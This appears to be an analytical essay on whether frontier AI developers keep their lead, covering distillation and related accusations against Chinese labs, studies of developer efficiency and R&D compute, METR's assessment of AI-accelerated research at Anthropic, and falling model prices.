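Employees know things that papers leave out, such as which experiments failed and which settings are fragile. The R1 paper lists nearly 200 authors and marks five who have since left DeepSeek, none of them among the 18 core contributors. One of the five, Luo Fuli, joined Xiaomi to work on its MiMo models. Outsiders can't tell how much Xiaomi learned from Luo, because it could also read DeepSeek's papers. For the same reason, there is no good measure of how quickly methods spread through hiring. People who leave can't take the code, data or chips, and confidentiality agreements limit what they may share.

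Rivals can also work out a method themselves, especially once they know it is possible. OpenAI said it had trained o1-preview with reinforcement learning but didn't publish the details, and R1 still caught up with o1-preview on benchmarks in 4.3 months.

Guo and colleagues report that an early version called R1-Zero learned to reason by trial and error. Its score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during reinforcement learning. The reward depended on the format and the final answer, so the model could improve in this stage without seeing anyone else's reasoning.

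R1 is an imperfect example of rediscovery, though, because its base model had probably learned something from OpenAI's models before the reinforcement learning began. DeepSeek says it didn't intentionally train the base model on those models' output, but acknowledges that its web data contained many answers they had generated. OpenAI accuses DeepSeek of deliberately distilling OpenAI's models.

### Why a stronger model's outputs save money

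In ordinary pretraining, the text shows only which token came next, such as "table" after "She put the cup on the". A teacher model's predictions can also show a student model that "counter" and "shelf" were likely and "cloud" was not. The student would need many more sentences to learn this from text alone.

The difference is larger in reinforcement learning. A model may write 10,000 tokens and receive a single score, which doesn't show where it went wrong, whereas a teacher model can give feedback on every token. The student also skips much of the search for good solutions, because the teacher's developer has already paid for the failed attempts.

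Distillation can replace human work as well. Lambert explains in *Synthetic Data and Modern Post-training Methods* that companies at first had to pay people for high-quality answers and reliable feedback. Model-written data is cheaper and faster to collect, but it became good enough for post-training only once models reached about GPT-4's ability.

The Qwen team measured the saving on a model with 8 billion parameters. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the hours and the distilled model's score. The costs are based on an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour.

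| Training | AIME 2024 score | Chip-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 55.0% | | |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6% | 17,920 | $35,840 |
| With distillation | 74.4% | 1,800 | $3,600 |

Distillation gave a better result than reinforcement learning for a tenth of the cost. Reinforcement learning made the model more reliable on problems it could already sometimes solve, but the share it could solve at least once in 64 attempts stayed at 90%. Distillation increased that share by teaching the model to solve new problems.

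The 1,800 hours don't include training the teacher. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) studied when distillation in pretraining saves compute if the teacher's training is counted. Their teachers and students had between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation saved compute only if the teacher already existed or had other uses, and only up to an amount of compute or data that grew with the size of the student. Beyond that, training the student directly did at least as well. A developer that needs one student and has no teacher is better off training the student directly.

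A rival would probably save less than Qwen did, because Qwen owned the teacher model and could use its full output probabilities, while a customer of a closed model usually sees only the text.

### Where the student falls short

A student model that imitates a teacher model tends to end up near the teacher's level. SIA-Lab, a joint laboratory of Tsinghua University and ByteDance, distilled a small model that scored 51.3 on the AIME into a larger one that scored 56.7, and the larger model's score fell to about 50. The researchers got a better result by teaching the larger model only what reinforcement learning had changed in the small one.

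A better teacher doesn't always produce a better student either. Busbridge and colleagues found that students eventually got worse as their teachers improved, because the students could no longer model the teacher's behavior. A follower with a small model may therefore gain little from access to the best teacher.

Long tasks cause another problem, because a student trained on fixed transcripts sees only situations that the teacher got into. A mistake partway through a task may put the student in a situation that no transcript covers, making further mistakes more likely. Qwen's method helps because the teacher marks the student's own attempts, but the teacher must be available throughout training. Even then, *On Policy Distillation* (jianyuh, 2026) discusses a paper in which the usual way of scoring individual tokens proved brittle on long tasks. Distillation may therefore close the gap faster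 on short benchmark questions than on the long jobs customers give to agents.

### Accusations and replies

OpenAI began raising concerns privately soon after DeepSeek released R1, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In a February 2026 memo to a US House committee, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on the work of American companies. In April, Mahmood, of the America First Policy Institute, told the committee that Google and xAI had made similar accusations.

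Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the most detailed public figures. Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed 13 million to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded when TechInformed published *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*.

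Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in June. The company didn't respond to a request for comment from the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper. *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) quotes a Chinese expert who called the accusation an attempt to "kick away the ladder". A later Tom's Hardware article, *Chinese military researchers and tech giants caught using Claude*, reported 151 million queries linked to Alibaba.

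In July, White House adviser Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling American models, including Anthropic's Fable 5, to make Kimi K3. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) reports a Moonshot employee's reply that Fable had become publicly available only 15 days before K3. Several AI experts objected that US officials had given no evidence and that nobody holds copyright in a model's output.

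The timing is good evidence against Moonshot having built K3 from scratch on Fable's answers, but weaker evidence against distillation late in training, which can be quick. Anthropic reports that MiniMax redirected nearly half of its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release earlier in the year. The timing also has no bearing on whether Moonshot distilled older Claude models.

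In September, US agencies named six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. China's commerce ministry called the distillation allegations groundless and described distillation as a neutral technique that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*). Anthropic agrees that distillation is often legitimate, but objects to fraudulent access and use by competitors. At the end of September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*).

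Some Chinese developers quite likely collected Claude's answers on a large scale. Anthropic says it traced accounts to specific researchers, and the companies have denied little in specific terms. But Anthropic competes with them and campaigns for export controls, and outsiders can't check its records. It is also much less clear how much the answers helped than how many were collected. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* notes that the disclosures don't measure distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

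If each exchange contains 2,000 tokens, the 151 million exchanges linked to Alibaba total roughly 300 billion tokens, equal to about 2% of the text DeepSeek used to pretrain V3. The 150,000 attributed to DeepSeek equal about 0.002%. Distillation on this scale can't replace much pretraining, but it could replace a lot of post-training data, since 150,000 examples is about the size of the datasets for R1's reward models. At an assumed $25 per million tokens, MiniMax's 13 million exchanges would cost only $650,000.

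ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, reportedly banned researchers from distilling rivals' models in 2023 and accepted slower progress as a result (Stan, 2026, *ByteDance banned AI distillation in 2023, before it was useful*). If ByteDance kept to the ban, comparing its position with that of other Chinese developers could give some idea of how much distillation helps, though their budgets also differ.

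### The "secret sauce" study

Delays in spreading methods matter only if some developers have better methods than others. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, looked for such differences in 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, the broad knowledge test, and fitted this formula:

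ln(score ÷ (1 − score)) = constant + 0.79 × log₁₀(compute) + period + developer + model

The period term captures progress that all developers share. The developer term, or "secret sauce", is a company's usual advantage over small developers with the same compute. The model term is whatever remains. Dividing a term by 0.79 and raising 10 to the result converts it into a multiple of compute. DeepSeek's developer term is 0.28, so it used compute about 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers. Microsoft's is 1.41, so it used compute about 60 times as efficiently.

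Across all 809 models, compute explains 32% of the variation in scores, the developer explains 14%, and shared progress explains about 7%. The remaining 47% is specific to individual models. Shared progress between the first and last periods still had the same effect on scores as using 7.5 times as much compute, or roughly 3.5 times as much per year. Nearly all of that progress had occurred by the middle period, which ended in June 2024.

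The researchers also compared the best model from the first period with the best from the last. In addition, they compared an early model that passed a low score with the smallest later model that passed the same score. The table shows each cause's contribution on the formula's scale.

| Cause | Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5 (best score) | Flan-UL2 to Minitron 4B (fixed score) |
|---|---|---|
| Change in compute | +2.9 | −1.4 |
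| Shared progress | +0.7 | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 | +0.8 |
| Individual model | −1.3 | 0.0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +0.1 |

At the frontier, extra compute accounts for more than all of the improvement. The compute needed to reach the fixed score fell 50-fold, and developers' own methods contributed about as much to that drop as shared progress did. Mertens and colleagues conclude that developers' own methods are mainly useful for making small models efficient, and that a company can't stay at the frontier without a great deal of compute.

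The frontier result depends on a doubtful estimate of GPT-4.5's training compute. The study uses an outside estimate of 10^27.6 FLOP, about 60 times Epoch AI's figure for GPT-5. If the true figure were ten times lower, the contribution of compute would fall from 2.9 to about 2.1, and the puzzling −1.3 for the individual model would shrink to about −0.5. Compute still dominated when the researchers repeated the analysis without models whose compute figures came from that source, but this also removed the closed models with the most secret methods.

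The study therefore can't show whether proprietary methods give the leading companies much of an advantage. OpenAI's developer term corresponds to a tenfold advantage over small developers, but its standard error is nearly as large as the term, so the data are consistent with no advantage. The estimates for Anthropic and xAI are just as uncertain.

Distillation also makes some developers look more efficient than they are. The researchers count a good teacher model as part of the secret sauce, but the compute figure covers only the student. Nvidia's Minitron 4B, the model at the end of the fixed-score comparison, is distilled. Its recorded compute is enough for only about 100 billion training tokens, so it can't include training the larger model Nvidia started from. Part of the 50-fold saving therefore comes from already having a teacher.

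Efficiency also varies widely within companies. After adjusting for release date, a major developer's models at the 90th percentile used compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th. If a company can't repeat its own best result, its advantage may come as much from particular choices of data and model size as from a lasting secret.

The researchers left reasoning models out of the study because they had no figures for the compute these models use when answering. When they added the ten excluded models, progress at the frontier depended less on scale. Much of the recent improvement has come from reasoning, so the 2022–2025 results may understate the value of methods in 2026. The study also gives each developer one fixed advantage for the whole period, so it can't show how quickly developers caught up with rivals' methods.

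### How much secrecy protects

The leading American companies now publish much less than they used to. In 2020, OpenAI disclosed the size of GPT-3 and the amount of text it was trained on. In its 2023 report on GPT-4, it withheld both, along with the training method and compute, citing competition and safety. It also hid o1's full reasoning from users, partly for competitive reasons, since hiding it makes the model harder to distil. METR had to leave some data out of its review of Anthropic's progress, partly because the details might help competitors.

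Companies must think their methods are worth protecting, because this secrecy denies their researchers recognition and reduces outside scrutiny. That doesn't show that secrecy works, and followers have stayed only three to ten months behind on most measures even though the leaders publish few of their methods. A leader can hide its methods, but it has to release a model to earn money from it, and rivals can then see what is possible and learn from the model's outputs.

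Secrecy probably protects data and the record of failed experiments better than it protects the main ideas. It also makes the exchange of methods uneven. DeepSeek and Alibaba publish detailed reports that OpenAI and Anthropic can use within months, while the American companies' own discoveries reach China more slowly. An efficiency gain that a Chinese developer publishes lowers the leaders' costs as well as the developer's, and the leaders have more compute to apply it to.

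## Why a leader can stay ahead while costs fall

The argument that falling costs destroy a lead has three premises: the cost of reaching an ability falls quickly, it falls for rivals too, and the ability still matters when they reach it. If all three are true, a leader that spends $500 million on a model gets an advantage that a rival can soon buy for $20 million.

Training costs fall several-fold a year on most estimates. Rivals share most of the fall, although better methods reach them late and export controls keep some of them from buying the newest chips. But the leader's costs are falling too, so by the time a rival can match the $500 million model, the leader can have a better one. That makes it doubtful that the older model's abilities will still matter.

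How much this helps the leader depends on what customers use the model for. A firm that uses AI to sort its email may be happy with last year's model, but a firm defending its software against hackers wants a model at least as good as the hackers' model. Epoch AI found that models that run on home graphics cards trail the frontier by a year or less, and concluded that a company would struggle to keep a market advantage based on a fixed level of ability. Companies therefore have to keep building better models or offer something else that customers value.

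### Spending the savings

Dario Amodei of Anthropic made this argument in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. DeepSeek had just released R1, and many investors thought cheap training would reduce demand for chips. Amodei replied that smarter models are so valuable that companies use their efficiency gains to train them, and increase their spending as well.

Amodei also argued that V3's low cost was roughly on trend. He estimated that costs fall about fourfold a year, and judged V3 to be weaker than the American models of a year earlier by about a factor of two in compute. Together these make a factor of eight, so it would have been normal for V3 to cost an eighth as much as those models. Amodei runs one of DeepSeek's competitors, and his essay defended export controls, but the argument about reinvestment doesn't depend on either fact.

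Spending data is consistent with this explanation. Cottier and colleagues found that the cost of the largest training runs grew 2.4-fold a year from 2016 to 2024. Training compute, measured in FLOP, has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, and Epoch AI attributes most of that growth to higher spending.

The newest figures cover all of a company's compute, including what it uses to serve customers. Josh You, in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, estimates that OpenAI's compute spending is growing threefold a year. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023, and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget, according to Epoch AI.

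Final training runs have not grown so steadily. GPT-5 took less training compute than GPT-4.5. But Epoch AI thinks developing GPT-5 probably took more compute in total, including experiments, because OpenAI's yearly spending on research compute was rising from about $5 billion to a projected $9 billion. A leader can therefore reinvest its savings without making the final run bigger. Anthropic may be doing the same, since it trained most of its 2026 models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP while its compute spending grew fourfold a year.

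Spending can't grow at this rate for long. Anthropic's third-quarter figure is close to $40 billion a year, and two more years of fourfold growth would take it to $640 billion. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the whole industry's capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year. The leading developers can keep growing for a while by taking a larger share of the world's AI chips, most of which are probably used for other work. After that, they can grow only as fast as the chip supply, and a smaller rival whose budget is still rising could narrow the gap.

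### The cost of finding out what works

A final training run comes at the end of a long search. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate what three companies spent on the final runs of their released models and compare it with the companies' total spending on compute for research and development (R&D).

| Company | Period | R&D compute | Share for final runs | Final runs | Everything else |
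|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% | $480 million | $4.5 billion |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% | $27 million | $189 million |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% | $32 million | $109 million |

"Everything else" includes test runs at various sizes, generating synthetic data, basic research, and training models that the company never released. OpenAI spent about nine dollars on this work for each dollar it spent on final runs. If DeepSeek had the same ratio, V3's $5.6 million run would imply about $58 million of research compute in total.

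OpenAI's figures come from press reports on documents that the company showed investors in September 2024, so the figures for the last quarter of that year were projections. The documents listed $3 billion for training compute and $1 billion for research compute, but the accounts spread the research cost over several years. Epoch AI guessed that the period was two years and counted $2 billion for 2024. If research compute were counted as only $1 billion, the share for final runs would be 12%. Most of the money for final runs probably went on GPT-4.5, which Epoch AI thinks used 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. At about $2 per chip-hour, the middle of those ranges gives a cost of roughly $390 million.

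These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the arithmetic, because chips sit idle more during research, while engineers fix bugs and restart failed jobs.

High search costs can help a follower as well as a leader. If nine-tenths of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival that learns the answer can skip most of the expense. Denain and Wu therefore expected followers to spend a larger share of their compute on final runs than OpenAI does. MiniMax does, but largely because of its video models. Without them its share falls to 12.2%, which is too low because the total still includes spending on video research. Z.ai's share is also close to OpenAI's. Three companies are too few, and the margins of error too wide, to establish whether followers generally spend a larger share on final runs, but Z.ai evidently still had a lot of searching to do. A follower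 that wants to overtake the leader has to pay for even more searching, because nobody has yet found the answers it needs.

More recently, Anthropic spent $8.9 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, according to its stock-market filing. Most of that went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers, as Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*. That puts R&D spending at $4.5 billion or more. At spring rental prices for compute, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $130 million, so even ten final runs of that size would have cost less than a third of the R&D total.

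In September 2026 Anthropic also published a breakdown of its research compute by purpose, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (Park, 2026), a Korean account of the figures, safety research took 6% of AI R&D compute in one week of July. That left up to 94% for making the models more capable, though one week may not be typical.

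Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, use a simple model of what experiments buy. If A is algorithmic efficiency and E is the compute a company uses for experiments, then

dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ

where β and λ are positive constants. Dividing both sides by A shows that efficiency's yearly percentage growth is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. Every improvement makes the next one harder to find, so a fixed budget for experiments produces slower and slower progress. A growing budget can offset this, and efficiency then settles into steady growth:

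growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of E

If the growth rate of experimental compute halves, so does the growth rate of efficiency.

The researchers estimate that efficiency has improved about 3.5-fold a year. They also find that OpenAI's R&D compute grew at nearly the same rate as its models' time horizon, which METR defines as the time a person needs for software tasks that a model can complete half the time. Time horizons have doubled every seven months, which is 3.3-fold growth a year. These rates imply that λ/β is about 1. In that case, a company with ten times its rival's experimental compute would end up with methods ten times as efficient, if neither learned anything from the other. If it also had ten times as much compute for the final training run, it would have 100 times its rival's effective compute.

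That is an extreme case, since rivals do learn from each other. The model also leaves out the number of researchers, which grew over the same period, so the data can't show how much of the progress came from compute. An appendix adds labour, and the result stays the same as long as labour and compute grow at similar rates. The model also predicts what happens when a leader's budget grows more slowly. OpenAI forecasts that its compute growth will slow around 2028. In the model, this slowdown means that AI able to complete month-long tasks half the time arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

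Scale-dependent gains also favour whoever has the most compute. Suppose a leader has 25 times a follower's compute and both switch from LSTMs to transformers. On the curves that Gundlach and colleagues fitted, matching the leader's transformer with an LSTM would take 72 times as much compute as matching the follower's, so the leader's efficiency gain from the switch is nearly three times as large. Yet the difference in loss between the two models shrinks slightly, from about 0.35 to 0.31 if the follower has 10²⁰ FLOP. The leader has therefore pulled ahead when measured by compute but not when measured by loss, and this choice of measure causes much of the disagreement about whether leads last.

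A large budget also makes it easier to identify methods that help only in large runs. A developer that can afford only small runs may test such a method, see no benefit and drop it.

### Models that help build their successors

A leader also has the best model to use for research. Anthropic reported that by August 2026 Claude was leading 26% of the company's AI R&D work, though it did none of it with full autonomy. If using models this way speeds up the search for better methods, the leader could extend its lead.

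The main evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, with the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and the use of AI. The data covered models that Anthropic had not released. METR dated these models by when most employees got access to them, but didn't test them itself. METR took no payment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models.

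METR measured progress with AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It fitted a trend to scores from March 2024 to October 2025 and compared the rise since then with that trend. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports the main results.

| Analysis | Pace since October 2025 relative to the earlier pace |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
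| Other ways of analysing the scores | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), changing the assumption about how task difficulty varies gives the much wider range in the next row, and most of the alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. METR suggests that the figure for all developers could be lower because the index understated Anthropic's earlier progress, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

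METR ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause of the current speed-up. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of it, but that other factors played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to program, and now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

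Readers can't check most of this because Anthropic, which had the right to remove non-public information, removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. That evidence included intermediate measures of progress, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of possible bottlenecks. The estimates of algorithmic progress would be the best evidence available on how fast methods improve at the frontier. Anthropic's reason was that the information could speed up other developers.

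METR also disclosed that one member of its team had turned down a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague had reviewed that person's work. Midway through the project, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides compute between safety and capabilities, so this assessment did not independently confirm the 6% figure for safety.

Scores on indexes like this rise with the logarithm of effective compute, so if effective compute had been growing 10-fold a year, doubling the pace means growing 100-fold a year. Suppose two developers both grow 10-fold a year and the leader has ten times the follower's effective compute, so the follower is a year behind. If only the leader doubles its pace, after a year it has 100 times the follower's effective compute, and the follower needs two more years to reach the level the leader has reached by then. But if both developers get the new methods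 or research tools at once, the leader's advantage stays at 10-fold and the lag falls to six months.

Rivals will probably get partial access to such tools, since they can often rent the leader's released models and use them for their own research. The leader's private advantage is the model it hasn't released yet, which is worth more if the leader uses it internally for a long time before release.

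Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much more productive researchers would have to become for AI to double overall progress. (Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.) If compute keeps growing at its old rate, all the extra progress has to come from better methods. With compute growing 3.4-fold a year and methods improving 3-fold, effective compute grows about 10-fold. Doubling progress on a log scale means growing 100-fold a year, so methods would have to improve about 30-fold, which is three times the old pace on the same scale. Cotra uses a range of two to three times. Research also needs experiments, and if labour and experimental compute matter equally, research output is proportional to the square root of labour, so labour would have to become four to nine times as productive. Because each discovery makes the next one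 harder, Cotra raises this to about ten times for work done in late 2026.

In informal polls, Anthropic employees said on average that the best internal model made them 12 times faster. That is close to Cotra's figure, but the agreement is weak evidence because the employees voted with emoji in Slack, and people can feel much faster without their company's models improving any faster. A 30-fold improvement in methods in one year is also hard to believe. An easier explanation would be that scores improved for the same effective compute, perhaps because of reinforcement learning.

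The blogger nostalgebraist has proposed an explanation of this kind, in which Anthropic got a late gain from reinforcement learning. A new training stage can grow very fast while it is small. If reinforcement learning takes 1% of a training budget, a developer can increase it 50-fold by giving it half the budget, without raising total spending. After that, it can double only once more before it can grow only as fast as the budget. A company that made this change later than its competitors would show a sudden but temporary acceleration.

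Some evidence supports this. Epoch AI found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, apparently because of reasoning models, whose scores made a one-off jump and then rose two to three times as fast as those of other models. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post on the rapid growth in the length of tasks models can do, predicts a slowdown in 2026 or 2027 as reinforcement learning takes up a sizeable share of compute. Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may also have been unusually slow, which would make an ordinary recovery look like an acceleration. But the scores of unreleased models kept rising quickly. Mowshowitz argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that the scores of public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos, but those of internal models can't.

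METR had data on compute for reinforcement learning and still attributed most of the current pace to AI. Its judgment carries some weight because it saw evidence that the public did not. But an outsider with only the scores could reasonably attribute the pace to either AI or a late gain from reinforcement learning. If AI is speeding up research, the leader's advantage can keep growing, whereas followers would have time to copy a reinforcement learning method.

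Davidson (2026) points out in *Updates from METR report* that if more research labour did double the pace, a shortage of experimental compute can't yet be a hard limit. This conflicts with the simple version of Whitfill and colleagues' model, in which extra labour makes no difference. Davidson still thinks compute could become the bottleneck later. That would also favour the leader, which has more compute.

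### The case for convergence

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that even a leader that keeps increasing its spending will eventually have little advantage. Their "meek" models are ones that developers train on a limited budget. The argument starts from the scaling law for compute,

L = E + k × C^(−γ)

where E is again the loss that compute can't remove and C is effective compute, which grows every year even for a follower with a fixed budget. The difference in loss is

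gap = k × (C_follower^(−γ) − C_leader^(−γ))

The gap can't exceed the first term, k × C_follower^(−γ), which shrinks towards zero as the follower's compute grows. The leader can't prevent this by scaling faster, because its loss can't go below E.

The fitted curve for the retro transformer gives an idea of how long this might take. In this illustration, the follower starts with 10²² FLOP and the leader with 25 times as much. The cost of a fixed ability falls 4.2-fold a year for both. The follower's budget stays fixed, while the leader raises its spending 2.4-fold a year.

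| Years | Leader's advantage in effective compute | Follower's loss | Leader's loss | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25-fold | 2.73 | 2.52 | 0.21 |
| 2 | 144-fold | 2.54 | 2.31 | 0.23 |
| 5 | 2,000-fold | 2.34 | 2.12 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 160,000-fold | 2.13 | 1.98 | 0.15 |
| 20 | a billion-fold | 1.96 | 1.91 | 0.05 |

The gap widens for the first two and a half years before it starts to close, and after ten years it is still almost three-quarters of its original size. No company could raise its spending 6,000-fold in ten years, so a real leader's advantage in compute would stop growing much sooner and the gap would close somewhat faster. The curve comes from very small models, so the dates are unreliable, but the order of events is more general. With these growth rates, a lead can grow for years even if the gap closes in the long run.

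The result also depends on the follower getting access to better methods. If the follower gained only from cheaper chips, at 1.4-fold a year, the gap would widen for about nine years and reach more than twice its original size. The gap would still close eventually, because chips alone would supply enough compute, but this would take longer than any business plan covers.

A more basic objection is that loss may be the wrong measure. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson assume that models keep predicting the same kind of text, and they argue from benchmark data that small differences in loss correspond to small differences in ability. That is plausible for short questions, but small differences in reliability add up over a task with many steps if one wrong step makes the model fail the whole task.

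| Failure rate per step (follower, leader) | Steps in the task | Follower succeeds | Leader succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1%, 0.5% | 100 | 37% | 61% |
| 0.1%, 0.05% | 100 | 90% | 95% |
| 0.1%, 0.05% | 1,000 | 37% | 61% |

When both models become ten times as reliable, the follower almost catches up on the 100-step task, but the leader is as far ahead on a 1,000-step task as it used to be on the 100-step one. These percentages are only illustrative because real agents can often notice and correct their mistakes, though a better model may also be better at correcting them.

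Whitfill and colleagues provide some evidence that ability on long tasks follows this second pattern. They treat an AI system's time horizon as proportional to its effective compute raised to a constant power. They tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, each with models of several sizes trained with the same methods. Time horizon rose with training compute in a roughly straight line on logarithmic scales, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation after allowing for differences between families and benchmarks.

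Their growth figures imply that the length of task a model can handle rises with about the square root of its effective compute. A leader with 25 times the follower's effective compute could then handle tasks five times as long. That ratio would stay the same as both models improved, so when the follower could do a day's work unaided, the leader could do a week's. If the leader kept raising its spending faster than the follower, the ratio would grow.

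The evidence for this is thin. Most of the time horizons in the test were estimates from other benchmarks, and the line flattened slightly for the largest models, as it would under diminishing returns. Adjusting for the balance between model size and data removed part of the flattening. Whitfill and colleagues don't consider the test decisive.

Whether followers catch up or the leader stays ahead therefore depends mostly on two assumptions. The first is whether each further multiple of compute keeps multiplying the length of task a model can do, or adds less and less. The second is whether valuable work has a ceiling that a follower can reach, or there is always longer and harder work that only the best model can do. Recognising handwritten digits has such a ceiling, but research and software engineering don't obviously have one. A leader in either of those fields can also use its current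 model to build the next one.

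## What a training lead earns before rivals match it

A developer pays for training before it earns anything from the model. It recovers the money from its margin, which is what customers pay minus the cost of serving them. If customers pay $10 per million tokens and serving them costs $3, a model that cost $500 million to train breaks even after about 71 trillion tokens. If competition cuts the margin from $7 to $1, breaking even takes 500 trillion. A trained model therefore loses value as rivals match it, so the developer has to earn back most of its money while the model is still scarce.

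### The falling price of use

The best study of how quickly that scarcity ends is Epoch AI's *The plunging price of thought* (September 2026), which Roodman and Bye (2026) summarise in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. Epoch's researchers took five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill such as chess, and worked out the lowest cost of reaching a given score at different dates over three years. They called that cost the price of thought.

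The price of reaching a given score fell about 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. It fell more slowly on games, at 39–43% a quarter, and faster on mathematics, at 50–52%. In one extreme case, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on a set of graduate-level science questions in January 2025 for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for $0.0004 a question, roughly 1/725 of the price.

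The 13-fold rate applies to the price of using a model, not the cost of training one, so it shouldn't be used in the formula for how long a follower needs to match a leader.

The price of a given score also falls more slowly over time. It falls 66% a quarter, or 75-fold a year, when a model first reaches the score, and 32% a quarter, or 4.7-fold a year, two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology drive the price down. If so, part of the early fall is the leader's premium disappearing. But the early fall would probably be steep even without a premium, because the first model to reach a score is often large or reasons at great length, which leaves a lot of room for savings.

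Thompson (2025), in *The Price of Progress*, found that the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell 5- to 10-fold a year. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found falls of 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the score, with the fastest in the most recent year. The 13-fold average is therefore a poor guide to how fast the price of any particular ability falls.

Investors may be paying for some of the fall by covering AI companies' losses. That seems truer of subscriptions than of the API, which developers pay for by the token. *SemiAnalysis最新对谈*, 许's Chinese account of a discussion among SemiAnalysis analysts, puts the gross margin on API sales (the share of revenue left after the cost of serving customers) above 85%. But a $200 monthly subscription can buy use worth $8,000 to $12,000 at API prices. At an 85% margin, a customer who used all of it would cost the company $1,200 to $1,800.

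### Recovering the cost of one model

Suppose a model earns a margin of M in its first quarter, its margin per token falls 47% each quarter, and customers keep buying the same number of tokens. Its lifetime margin is

M × (1 + 0.53 + 0.53² + …) = M ÷ 0.47 ≈ 2.1 × M

Nearly half of what a training lead earns comes in the first quarter, and 92% comes in the first year. To recover $500 million, the model has to earn about $235 million in its first three months.

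Growing volume makes this much easier. If the number of tokens sold grows by a factor of v each quarter, the lifetime margin becomes M ÷ (1 − 0.53v), as long as 0.53v is less than 1.

| Growth in volume per quarter | Each quarter's margin relative to the one before | Margin over four quarters | Lifetime margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53% | 2.0 × M | 2.1 × M |
| 25% | 66% | 2.4 × M | 3.0 × M |
| 47% | 78% | 2.9 × M | 4.5 × M |
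| 100% | 106% | 4.4 × M | no limit |

Growth of 47% doesn't offset a fall of 47%, because 1.47 × 0.53 is 0.78. Volume has to grow 89% a quarter to keep the total margin level. The growth in the last row can't continue for long. The lifetime figures above it are also generous, because customers usually move to a model's successor well before its margin has run out. *The moat is moot* (Nicolas, 2026), a blog post on AI companies' profits, puts the median release cycle of OpenAI and Anthropic at eight weeks. The four-quarter column is probably more realistic than the lifetime figures.

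The example also assumes that the cost of serving falls as fast as the price. If the price starts at $10 and the cost stays at $3, the margin falls from $7 to $2.30 and then to nothing, so the total margin over the model's life is only 1.3 times the first quarter's. The total is also lower if we use the study's changing rate instead of its average. With constant volume, a price decline that starts at 66% a quarter and slows evenly to 32% gives a total of about 1.6 times the first quarter's. But a leader may not have to match the price of the cheapest equally capable model at once, because customers need time to find it, test it and move their work.

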